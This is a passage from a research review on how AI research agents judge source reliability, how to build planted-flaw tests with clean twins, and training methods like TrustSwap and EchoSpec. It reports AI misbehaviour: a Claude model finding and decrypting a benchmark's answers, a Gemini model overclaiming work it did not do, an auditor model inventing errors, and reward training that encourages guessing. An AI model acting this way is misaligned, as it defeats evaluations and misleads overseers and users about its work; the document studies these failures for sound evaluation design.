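Giving a model the exact reliability doesn't solve the problem either. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told small Qwen and Gemma models how often a predictor was right on questions with four options, and which option it had chosen. If the predictor is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of its chosen option by

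$$\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

This multiplier is 361 times as large for a predictor that is right 95% of the time as for one that is right 5% of the time. Qwen's average response was only about 4.3 times as large, and Gemma's 1.5 times. Both models moved towards the option chosen by a predictor that was supposedly never right. These models have only a few billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

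*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and found large differences between model families. A Gemma model followed the source 1%, 9% and 59% of the time, respectively, and a Claude model 3%, 2% and 20%. A Qwen model followed it 26–28% of the time whatever its stated reliability. A large rise at 90% isn't necessarily a mistake, since an unsure model should often defer to a source that reliable.

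Only Pradhan and Goley, using the group chat described earlier, tested how much models trust a source with an internal inconsistency. In a further experiment, they asked the models which source in the chat was most credible. The models chose the source with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% when the same source gave no method or statistics. The impossible statistics should have lowered the models' trust, but they did little to reduce the credibility the source gained from looking rigorous.

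### TrustSwap

Designers who attach a trust label to each source have to decide which parts of the system's output the label should affect. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the evidence should determine the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. The paper's test, TrustSwap, changes the labels and keeps every text and source name the same.

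Each model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, with each source labeled HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It returns a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient), a confidence level and an assessment of whether more searching is needed. Su and colleagues then swap the HIGH and LOW labels and run the model again. They count a changed verdict only if the model was at least 70% confident in one of the two runs.

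The experiment covered five models and 1,584 claims from three datasets, with two prompts. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more searching. The models therefore treated the labels as signs of reliability. But swapping the labels also changed 4–23% of the confident verdicts of the Qwen3 models, and 16–50% of those of Veri-R1, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to check facts.

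One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH labels, a trained Qwen3 model answered with 95% confidence that the evidence supported the claim. With LOW labels, it requested more evidence and its confidence fell to 30–50%, as intended, but its verdict also changed to insufficient evidence.

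Most changed verdicts were like this one, with the model switching to or from "insufficient evidence". Switches between "supports" and "refutes" are more worrying, and made up 13–40% of the changes in the main setting, which used real-world claims and a neutral prompt. For the smaller trained Qwen3 model, 74% of these reversals occurred where some sources were HIGH and none was LOW. Su and colleagues argue that weighing evidence by reliability can't explain them, because the swap lowers all the HIGH sources together. But a MEDIUM source in the same set would then become the most trusted, so some of these reversals could be reasonable.

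Explaining the rule in the prompt made the results worse. The rate of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 8.9% to 20.0%. The prompt also advised models not to commit to a verdict when they had only low-trust evidence, which probably explains most of the increase.

### Training on both sets of labels

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't remove the problem. Su and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, with rewards for the right format, verdict and citations. For the larger model, the share of confident verdicts that changed rose from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main setting. Reversals became less common, so the increase may have come from the model answering "insufficient evidence" more often after training.

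Their remedy, trust-swap augmentation, shows the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and the correct verdict stays the same. The model makes eight attempts at each version, and GRPO compares each attempt only with others at the same version. An attempt that changes its verdict because of the labels therefore scores worse than one that follows the evidence. The reward has no term for confidence or searching, so the model can still adjust both.

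In a model with 4 billion parameters, this method reduced changed verdicts by 7–35% relative to ordinary training in four of the six combinations of dataset and prompt. In the main setting, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, while accuracy was about the same (61.7% and 62.3%). The labels still affected the model's confidence and search requests. The model also changed fewer verdicts when all the labels were replaced with UNKNOWN, a change it had never seen in training, so it had not just learned to ignore one particular swap.

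The gain came entirely from fewer switches to or from "insufficient evidence", and reversals were as common as before. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no detectable effect. Its rate was 14.7%, compared with 15.0% after ordinary training (95% interval for the difference: −2.2 to +1.3 points), so the benefit could still be as large as it was for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model was also trained for the same 25 steps at a quarter of the learning rate, so it may have learned less.

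Rewarding the desired behaviour directly worked less well. Su and colleagues tried rewarding agents for confidence and searching that matched the sources' trust labels. This seemed promising in a single training run but showed no benefit across five. Part of the reward scored confidence in the verdict with the calibration formula $1-|p-y|$, which encourages exaggerated confidence.

### Should trust labels affect the verdict?

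Su and colleagues' best argument is that labels can be wrong, out of date or manipulated. If labels can change the verdict, an attacker who controls them can change it without altering the evidence. When the label is kept out of the verdict, the model can still express doubts about the source by lowering its confidence and asking for more evidence. A reader can also check a verdict against the quoted evidence, but may have no way to check a label.

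Credibility-aware methods let labels influence the answer, and the best argument for them is that reliability is sometimes the only useful evidence. Suppose two sources give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and nothing else distinguishes the answers. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the more reliable source's answer are

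$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6} = 6,$$

or about 86%. Ignoring reliability would leave the agent at 50%. If the labels were exchanged, the better answer would change too, even though the text had not.

In an example from Hwang and colleagues, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 26% and 32% gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, and a third with 89% gave November 2017. A simple majority vote produced the wrong year, but weighting the votes by reliability produced the right one.

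In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to use labels that rate each document's credibility as high, medium or low, a method they call credibility-aware generation. They collected about 15,000 examples with labelled documents. GPT-3.5 was given the correct answers and wrote explanations that referred to the labels, and the models learned to produce similar explanations. On multiple-choice news questions where half to three quarters of the articles were fake, a Mistral model with this training scored 61.3%, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was given the labels but not the training, scored 31.5%.

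This is good evidence that labels help when they are right. The labels in the news test were always right, because Pan and colleagues gave fake articles low source ratings and real ones high ratings. TrustSwap deliberately makes labels wrong. Each experiment therefore supports its own rule under conditions that favour it, and a fair comparison would need labels that are wrong at a known, realistic rate. Pan and colleagues' training labels also reflected only how well a document matched the question, so the models may have learned to follow labels regardless of what they meant.

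A system's accuracy also depends on how it uses information about reliability. Ge and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on 611 claims with conflicting evidence. Its accuracy was 71.4% without source information, 67.8% when credibility scores influenced which passages it saw, and 73.2% when it read a description of each source alongside the passages. A credible page may not contain the relevant evidence, and removing unreliable pages can hide the claim that needs rebutting. The gain from the descriptions is modest, and all three scores are below the 79.5% that a program would have scored by always answering "no". *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports better results from ranking by source type, but its collection had only 120 health documents.

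How much a research agent should rely on a source's reliability label depends on whether it can check the claim. If a ledger, a calculation or the original record settles the question, the label shouldn't change the answer. If the agent has only two conflicting assertions, it should favour the more reliable source and say that it did so because of that source's track record. It should abstain if the difference in reliability is small or the label is doubtful.

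An internal inconsistency is part of the evidence, so it can justify changing a verdict even under Su and colleagues' rule, whatever label the source has.

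## Building a test of whether the agent notices

A fair test gives the research agent an ordinary task that leads to an official-looking document with one planted flaw, and never mentions the flaw. Other runs use the same document without the flaw, because otherwise an agent that flagged every document would get a perfect score. No published test appears to plant mismatched dates or unverifiable hashes for agents that browse the web. The closest one plants conflicting numbers in folders of documents, and agents working alone flagged only 16% of the conflicts. Much of the other evidence on test design comes from experiments with false claims.

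### The nearest published tests

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 11 due-diligence tasks, in which an agent reviews folders of documents and writes a report on red flags. They created 73 conflicts by replacing a recurring number in some folders but not others. The agents received their usual instructions, which didn't mention the changes. A report passed on a conflict only if it pointed out the discrepancy and compared the two figures accurately.

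The test covered GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When a single agent did all the work, it read both numbers in 50.2% of cases and flagged the conflict in only 16.2%, even though its task was to find problems. The conflicts were between files in different folders, so they meet the definition of an internal inconsistency only where one file cites the other. Zhang and colleagues report no results on unaltered folders, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, as it is for the consulting tasks of Asthana and colleagues.

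Tests that involve web browsing have focused on deception. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) puts a plausible but false article at the top of the search results in an invented miniature internet. *ScamWorld* (2026) rebuilds real scam sites and records how web agents behave when they encounter one during a task. A document in either test could be internally consistent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a report's claim, through its citation and the cited passage, to the reliability of the source.

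### Making a flawed document and its clean twin

Suppose a developer wants to test whether an agent notices mismatched dates. The construction has six steps:

1. **Choose a real research task.** The agent has to find out whether electric ferries cost less to run than diesel ferries on short crossings.
2. **Write an official-looking document that the search will lead to.** An invented body, the Kestrel Sound Port Authority, publishes an evaluation of its electric ferry, with a reference number, tables and a contact address. It gives an average energy cost per crossing, which a good report would want to use.
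3. **Plant one flaw of a known type.** The evaluation carries the date 10 May 2024, but its average covers crossings "from March 2023 to June 2024".
4. **Make the clean twin.** The developer changes "June" to "April" and nothing else.
5. **Have people check both versions.** Readers who look for inconsistencies should find the conflicting dates in the flawed version and nothing in the twin.
6. **Serve each version in a closed search environment.** This is a fixed collection of pages with its own search engine. The agent gets the same question in both cases, and each run starts with no memory of the others.

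Planting exactly one flaw is hard because changing a single word can create two contradictions. If the evaluation also mentioned a fourteen-month trial, for example, that would fit March 2023 to April 2024 but not March 2023 to June 2024. The flaw also has to affect the answer, or the test would count an agent as missing it for sensibly not mentioning a trivial error. Here the flaw matters because the average supposedly includes seven weeks that hadn't happened yet. Both versions can include a revision history with no later changes, so that an update to the document can't explain the discrepancy.

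The design of the clean twin depends on the flaw. For an unverifiable hash, the twin links to a file that produces the printed hash, and the flawed version omits the link. For a circular citation, the developer can redirect a link to an independent record, much as in the links-only pairs in *LaunderBench*. *DRNoise* also compares two versions of each task, but one of them lacks the false document. A clean twin keeps the document, so any difference in the agent's behaviour beyond chance must come from the flaw.

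Human checks are important because it is easy to make mistakes in the test material. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade research agents, had two annotators confirm that each altered example contained the planted failure, that the original did not, and that the alteration caused no other major problem. Their agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

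The clean versions need as much attention as the flawed ones. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 196 false notices and a legitimate counterpart for each. After running two of the models, they found that the legitimate requests for 58 payment items called for the wrong tool, so the scoring had marked every correct action as a failure, which would have made careful models look unhelpful. They rebuilt the requests and ran all five models on the new versions.

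A closed environment lets the developer control the order of the search results and log every page the agent opens. It also keeps fabricated documents off the public web, where the bixonimania preprints misled people as well as chatbots. Agents on the open web may also find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists places where benchmark questions and answers can turn up, including GitHub, Hugging Face and flashcard sites.

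The environment also needs a few supporting pages, such as a home page for the port authority and a local news story about the ferry. Otherwise a careful agent could reasonably flag both versions because it can't trace the publisher.

### Why the test should not ask about credibility

A developer might want the agent to rate each source before using it, but Kanaan and colleagues found that asking for a rating changes the behaviour the rating is supposed to predict. In their main experiment, a model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7 and was then asked to act on it, for example by making a payment or submitting a login code. They also ran the test without the rating. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

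| Model | Acted, after rating (%) | Acted, no rating (%) | Acted on notices it had rated 3 or lower (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 98 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83 | 91 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 97 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 48 | 27 |

The models acted on 27–99% of the false notices that they had rated as untrustworthy. Omitting the rating raised harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 18). The increase was 27 points for notices about payments and login details, and 7 points for notices about schedules, locations and procedures.

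Asking for a credibility rating probably acts as a hint. It makes credibility the topic of the conversation, and the model's low rating is still in the context when the request arrives. An agent doing ordinary research gets no such hint, so a test that asks for ratings first will probably overestimate how careful the agent usually is.

These notices were false but did not necessarily contradict themselves, and a model often could not check a claim about a schedule. The user also asked directly for the harmful action. When the user only forwarded the details and asked the assistant to handle it, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. The exact rates may not carry over to research reports, but the effect of the rating is a good reason not to mention credibility in the question.

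Other parts of the prompt can give similar hints. The instruction "Check your sources carefully" can lead the agent to look for flaws, as can a notes template with a space for problems with each source. If the version released to users will include that template, the test should include it too, because the template is part of the agent. The developer shouldn't add one only for the test.

After the main run, the developer can still usefully show the model the ferry evaluation in a new session and ask directly whether it contains any inconsistencies. If the model finds the conflicting dates then but missed them while researching ferries, it had the ability to notice them and didn't use it. Pradhan and Goley found the same gap with impossible statistics.

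### Four outcomes

Each run in which the agent reads the flawed passages should get one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens in the ferry example |
|---|---|
| Flagged in the report | The report warns that the evaluation covers a period ending after its own publication date |
| Noticed in the working notes but left out | The notes mention the conflict, but the report mentions neither the conflict nor the cost |
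| Avoided without explanation | The report relies on other sources, and nothing in the notes shows that the agent noticed the dates |
| Repeated as fact | The report gives the cost per crossing without mentioning the conflict |

An agent can also write in its notes that a claim is flawed and still report the claim as fact. Such a run belongs in the last category because the user sees no warning, but the developer should record that the agent noticed the flaw. An instruction to carry warnings into the report might fix this failure, but better checking would not.

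*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction among 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure. In 41 runs no agent mentioned this evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Most of the mistakes were the agents' own decisions or inventions, not flaws in a source, and a language model classified the runs. Still, both kinds of failure were common enough to count separately.

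A model may not write down everything that affects its choices, so the lack of a note about the dates is weak evidence that the agent didn't notice the problem. If the agent leaves out the ferry's cost in 30% of runs with the flawed version and 29% with the clean twin, it is probably doing so for reasons unrelated to the dates. A rate of 60% with the flawed version would suggest that the dates had influenced it.

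Some runs fit none of the four outcomes because the agent never read both dates. The developer should check the log for this, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In an example from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported evaluating 210 issue packets, but it had opened only 24 of the project's 519 files. It flagged none of the planted defects, at least two of which were in records it never opened.

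### From counts to useful rates

Suppose the developer makes 200 flawed documents and a clean twin for each, and the agent reads them all in separate runs. It flags 120 of the planted flaws and raises false alarms about 20 of the twins. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ documents, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

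or 7 percentage points for the hit rate and 4 for the false-alarm rate.

This formula assumes the documents are independent. Testing 20 documents ten times each would also give 200 results, but a less precise estimate of how the agent handles new documents. Zhang and colleagues' rate for single agents comes from 438 results, but these cover only 73 conflicts in 11 tasks, so it is less certain than a rate from 438 independent results would be.

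A measure called $d'$ ("d-prime") combines the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here $z(0.60)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28, so $d'$ is about 1.5. An agent that couldn't tell flawed documents from clean ones would score zero.

Another agent might flag 90% of the flawed documents and 40% of the twins. Its $d'$ is also about 1.5, so it is no better at telling the two apart and is just quicker to raise a flag. A second measure, the response criterion, captures this tendency:

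$$c = -\frac{z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})}{2}.$$

It is about +0.5 for the agent with a 60% hit rate and −0.5 for the agent with a 90% hit rate. A higher value means more reluctance to flag.

How often a flag is right also depends on how common flaws are. For efficiency, the test uses flawed documents half of the time, but suppose the true share is 5%. Of 1,000 real documents, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound. The more reluctant agent would flag 30 of the flawed documents and 95 of the sound ones, so only 24% of its flags would be right. The quicker agent would flag 45 flawed documents and 380 sound ones, so 11% of its flags would be right.

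With a hit rate of 60%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for 80% of the flags to be right. A test with 200 clean twins is too small to show this, because even if the agent raised no false alarms, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The developer would need about 380 clean twins without a single false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.8%. A test of an agent that will work unattended therefore needs more clean twins.

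### Scoring reports with another model

Reading 400 long reports takes people a lot of time, so developers often ask another model to score them. *Time to REFLECT* gives reason to be cautious about these scores. The benchmark pairs transcripts and reports from research agents with copies that contain one planted failure, such as an error in reasoning or the use of evidence. Each judge model scores both versions and is correct only if it gives the original a higher score. The best accuracy among 14 judges was 45.7% for failures in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for finished reports.

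Equal scores count as wrong, so the judges' accuracy shouldn't be compared with a coin toss. Qwen3-32B had 0% accuracy on reasoning failures, probably because it usually gave both versions the same score. Many of the judges' errors may therefore come from failing to detect a difference, rather than from scoring the worse version higher.

Accuracy rose when the judges scored only the relevant step or passage. On finished reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 32.5% to 56.9%, the best result in that comparison. That is still a poor score, but the judge had to find the problem itself and then lower the grade because of it.

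Judging a planted-flaw test is easier because the developer already knows what is wrong. The judge only has to answer a question like "Does the report point out that the evaluation covers a period ending after its publication date?" It doesn't have to find the conflicting dates, decide how serious they are or weigh them against the report's good points. Narrow checks have worked well in other tests. Zhu and colleagues' judge, which decided whether a report endorsed one specific conclusion, almost always agreed with human readers. Kanaan and colleagues checked mechanically for specific harmful content in a model's tool call, and the results matched human labels in 56 of 60 trials.

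The judge should also quote the sentence that earns the credit, so that a program can check that the sentence is in the report. Models sometimes invent evidence. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find errors planted in academic papers. Some of the planted errors were absurd phrases, and the model also reported similar phrases that it had made up, including a "telepathic squirrel".

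A genuine quotation can still concern the wrong conflict. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge's decisions by hand and found three in which it had given credit for a different comparison near the planted one. A developer should therefore name both passages in the question and have people check a sample of the answers.

A judge given a list of planted flaws might also dismiss a real inconsistency that the document's writer introduced by accident. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found a similar problem in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, where they asked models to identify citations to internet standards that newer documents had replaced. For 24 outdated citations, they deleted the replacement from the official record. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 from the texts alone, but only one when it had the incomplete record. A person should check whether a flag that isn't on the judge's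 list is right before counting it as a false alarm.

### Finding where the flaw was lost

The developer knows which two passages conflict, so a program can look for them in the pages the agent opened, its notes, the material given to the writer and the final report. If one passage is in the opened pages but not in the notes, the note-taking needs fixing. If both reach the writer but the report doesn't mention the conflict, the writer needs fixing.

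Zhang and colleagues traced their planted numbers this way under three arrangements. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent wrote the report and could choose whether to use workers. In the third, the lead agent still wrote the report but had to rely on workers for all the reading.

| Arrangement | Both numbers read (%) | Both numbers reached the lead agent (%) | Conflict flagged (%) |
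|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 50.2 | 50.2 | 16.2 |
| Lead agent could use workers | 62.8 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| Workers did all the reading | 68.7 | 24.4 | 13.2 |

When workers did all the reading, the system read more of the conflicting pairs but flagged fewer of them. The workers reported both numbers for only 35.2% of the pairs they had collectively read. A number can look unremarkable to a worker who hasn't seen the file that contradicts it. When one worker had read both numbers, the system flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When the numbers were split between workers, it flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a single agent.

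The trace can also show that agents with the same score have different weaknesses. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each flagged 15.8% of the conflicts, but GPT-5.6 Luna had read both numbers in 69.9% of cases and Haiku in only 21.2%. Reading more thoroughly would probably help Haiku most, while GPT-5.6 Luna mainly needs to compare what it has already read.

If the report repeats a flawed claim as fact, the developer can also trace the claim backwards. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* does this for citation errors. It starts with a badly supported sentence in the final report and checks whether the inputs of the agent that wrote it properly supported it. If they didn't, that agent introduced the error. If they did, the check moves to the agent that supplied the supporting text, and continues until it finds the error or reaches a source page.

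In the research system AI-Q, this method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, which assembles the report. Counting each agent's mistakes would have made the researcher agents look worse, because they made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. But many of the researchers' mistakes never reached the report.

The method assumes that each agent's inputs are sound, so it needs one change before it can locate where an inconsistency was missed. If a reader copies the ferry's cost correctly and the writer cites it correctly, the trace leads back to the evaluation without finding any error. The developer should instead check whether each agent received both dates, and whether it passed on both or gave a warning. The flaw was lost at the first agent that received both dates but dropped at least one and gave no warning. People should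 also check some of these decisions, since the original method matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

### How a test can mislead

An agent may recognize a planted flaw by its writing style. *MedFabric* (2026) examined this problem with pairs of real and fabricated medical answers. In an older dataset, a program that used only style could identify the fabricated answer 80.4% of the time. In the new dataset, where a language model had rewritten the real answers too, style-based and word-based programs scored 31–56%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer can check for this problem by running the same kind of program on the flawed documents and their twins.

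Changing one word leaves little room for a difference in style, but longer edits may not fit their surroundings. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34% of 50 planted contradictions did not follow coherently from the sentences around them, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The choice of writer also matters, since *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, found that GPT-5's errors were generally harder to identify than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Using several models and some human writers makes the result less dependent on one writer's habits.

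Agents can also work out that they are being tested. The Decoder describes how Claude Opus 4.6 became suspicious of the unusual structure of a question from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. It identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted all 1,266. Anthropic later searched for more answers that the model had obtained in unintended ways and lowered the model's multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The effect on scores could be larger in a test of noticing, because an agent that suspects a test may start looking for a trick.

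*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses two checks that would suit this kind of test. In one, a judge compares a test transcript with a real one and chooses the more realistic. In the other, a program scans the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected it was being evaluated. Developers could report results with and without the runs that show such signs. They could also scatter the flawed documents among many ordinary tasks, since an agent that keeps finding contradictions may begin to expect them.

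An agent that already knows the answer can reject a false figure without noticing that the document contradicts itself. Using invented organizations makes this less likely, and the developer can check for prior knowledge by asking the question without any documents. Dates can also lead an agent to report an error where there is none, as when GPT-4o called a genuine 2025 date impossible. The clean twin contains almost all of the same dates, so the agent will usually raise the same false alarm there.

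Finally, a score based only on hits rewards indiscriminate suspicion. When Kanaan and colleagues added a general warning about fraud, Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its correct actions on legitimate notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. Even an irrelevant prompt can make a model more suspicious. In a separate experiment, an unrelated message lowered Gemma-2-27B's credibility ratings for text written by a model instructed to mislead. It lowered the ratings for genuine information even more, so Gemma became worse at telling misleading text from genuine information.

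## Training the agent, and what prompts and filters achieve without it

Training can teach a research agent to search past misleading pages, but the usual reward teaches it to stop early and guess. EchoSpec, a training method from November 2026, halved how often a small model followed eight copies of a false claim, but the model still answered only one question in six correctly. A defensive prompt and a duplicate filter hardly helped on the same test. Nearly all of these experiments concern false claims on pages that do not contradict themselves, and no published experiment appears to train agents to notice internal inconsistencies in the documents they find. The recipe below for dates, hashes and circular citations is therefore an untested proposal.

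### Why rewarding correct answers can backfire

Developers usually train search agents on questions with short, known answers. Under an exact-match reward, the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary training collection, the first page that states an answer is usually right, so the agent gains little by checking further. A wrong guess and a refusal both score 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting that the evidence is missing.

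*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. *BAPO* (2026) finds that rewarding only correctness makes search agents less reliable, and *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that such rewards also encourage shortcuts and allow hallucination.

*EchoSpec* measures both effects on 1,114 questions that require more than one Wikipedia article. The agents could make up to four searches, each returning three passages from a collection of 21 million. The experimenters left the primary evidence in place and added echoes, which repeated a false claim in different words without evidence. Across five untrained models and seven published search agents, eight echoes overturned 58–73% of the answers that had been correct without them. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did about as badly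 as the 7-billion one.

Exact-match training made the problem somewhat worse, raising Qwen2.5-7B's conditional deference under eight echoes from 58.8% to 67.7%. Search-R1, a published agent trained this way, normally made about 2.5 searches per question, but only 1.9 when there were eight echoes, whether true or false. It apparently stopped searching once it had found an answer, regardless of how good the evidence was.

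The effect on abstention was larger. When the experimenters deleted the evidence for a question, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained 47% of the time, but after 100 steps of exact-match training it abstained only 3–14% of the time. However, much of the abstention that training removed had been indiscriminate, since every model tested abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

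### Five versions of each question

EchoSpec trains an agent on altered versions of the collection in which the correct response is known. One of its test questions asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The agent has to find out that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and then that Hearst entered publishing in 1887. Applied to this question, the five changes would be:

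| Change to the collection | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add reworded copies of the passage about Hearst | 1887 |
| Add echoes giving 1890 | 1887 |
| Add echoes giving 1887 | 1887 |
| Edit the passage about Hearst to give 1890 | 1890 |
| Delete the passage and any others that reveal the answer | Abstain |

The true and false echoes are identical except for the year, so the agent can't tell which to believe from their style or number. Training on the edited passage teaches the agent to follow the evidence it finds, even if it remembers a different answer. TrustSwap also trains on the same claim under different conditions, but changes only the trust labels.

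Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, and untrained agents rarely search past the echoes. EchoSpec therefore starts with demonstrations:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, receives the question and a temporary note naming the articles that lead to the answer.
2. It makes four attempts at each selected version of the question.
3. A program keeps an attempt only if it finds the primary passage and gives the right answer, or abstains after at least three searches when the passage is missing. The attempt can't use an article's name in a search before the name has appeared in the question or an earlier result, and it can't mention the note.
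4. The program removes the note, and the smaller model learns to imitate the 3,582 attempts that remain.

The third step matters because a demonstration that went straight to Hearst would teach the smaller model to use information it won't have. In the Flannery test, Search-R1 stopped after one search and answered 1890. The agent trained with EchoSpec saw the same echoes, but it also noticed Hearst's name in the article on Flannery, searched for Hearst, and found 1887.

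### When the agent should answer

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a penalty, $\lambda$, for wrong answers:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer with the primary passage retrieved, or correct abstention} \\ 0.25 & \text{right answer without the primary passage} \\ 0 & \text{abstention although the evidence is available} \\ -\lambda & \text{anything else.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary passage and its best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering then has an expected reward of

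$$p \times 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda.$$

Abstaining earns 0, so the agent should answer only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is about 9% with $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, and 50% with $\lambda = 1$. An exact-match reward has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

The agent also earns a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for the articles leading to it. The bonus depends only on what the agent retrieved, not on whether it then answers or abstains. This encourages searching without changing the threshold.

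The 9% threshold applies only when the evidence is available, and an agent that hasn't found the passage can't know whether it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the passage is missing. Abstaining then has an expected reward of 0.2, while answering has an expected reward of only $0.8 \times 0.25 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, even if the agent would certainly be right whenever an answer existed. The reward favours abstention quite strongly until the agent finds the passage, which may be one reason it often abstains on answerable questions.

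### How standard GRPO cancels the penalty

GRPO, the group method described in the first section, subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. The division removes the effect of $\lambda$ when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose the agent makes six attempts, abstains in two and gives a wrong answer in four, with no difference in bonuses. The scores are $0, 0, -\lambda, -\lambda, -\lambda, -\lambda$, with a mean of $-2\lambda/3$ and a standard deviation of

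$$\frac{\lambda\sqrt{2 \times 4}}{6} \approx 0.47\lambda.$$

Each abstention is $2\lambda/3$ above the mean, and each wrong answer is $\lambda/3$ below it. Dividing by $0.47\lambda$ cancels $\lambda$ and gives $+1.41$ and $-0.71$.

| Penalty | Abstention, mean subtracted only | Wrong answer, mean subtracted only | Abstention, also divided | Wrong answer, also divided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | +0.067 | −0.033 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
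| $\lambda = 1$ | +0.67 | −0.33 | +1.41 | −0.71 |

A tiny penalty thus encourages abstention in these groups as strongly as a huge one. If one of six attempts is right and the others are wrong, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the right answer's reward is 0.92 above the mean. Without the division, this is about fourteen times as strong as the push towards abstention in the failed group, but with the division the right answer gets +2.24 and the ratio falls to 1.6.

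In *EchoSpec*'s experiments, standard GRPO with $\lambda = 0.1$ drove abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. EchoSpec therefore subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. This normalization step is worth checking first when adding a small penalty to a standard training program.

### Prompts and filters on the same test

*EchoSpec* compares its trained model with several defences that leave the model unchanged. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the retrieved pages into two clusters by similarity and discards a cluster whose pages are suspiciously alike. The model then compares the remaining pages with its own knowledge. MADAM-RAG, introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives each page to a separate agent. The agents debate their answers over several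 rounds, and an aggregator writes the final answer.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last three columns give the share of questions on which it found the primary passage despite eight echoes, the share it then answered correctly, and how often it abstained when the evidence was missing.

| Method | Deference, one echo (%) | Deference, eight echoes (%) | Found passage (%) | Correct (%) | Abstained, evidence missing (%) |
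|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
| Defensive prompt | 42.1 | 61.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 52.7 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 41.3 | 63.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 46.7 |
| TrustRAG | 35.4 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 48.0 |
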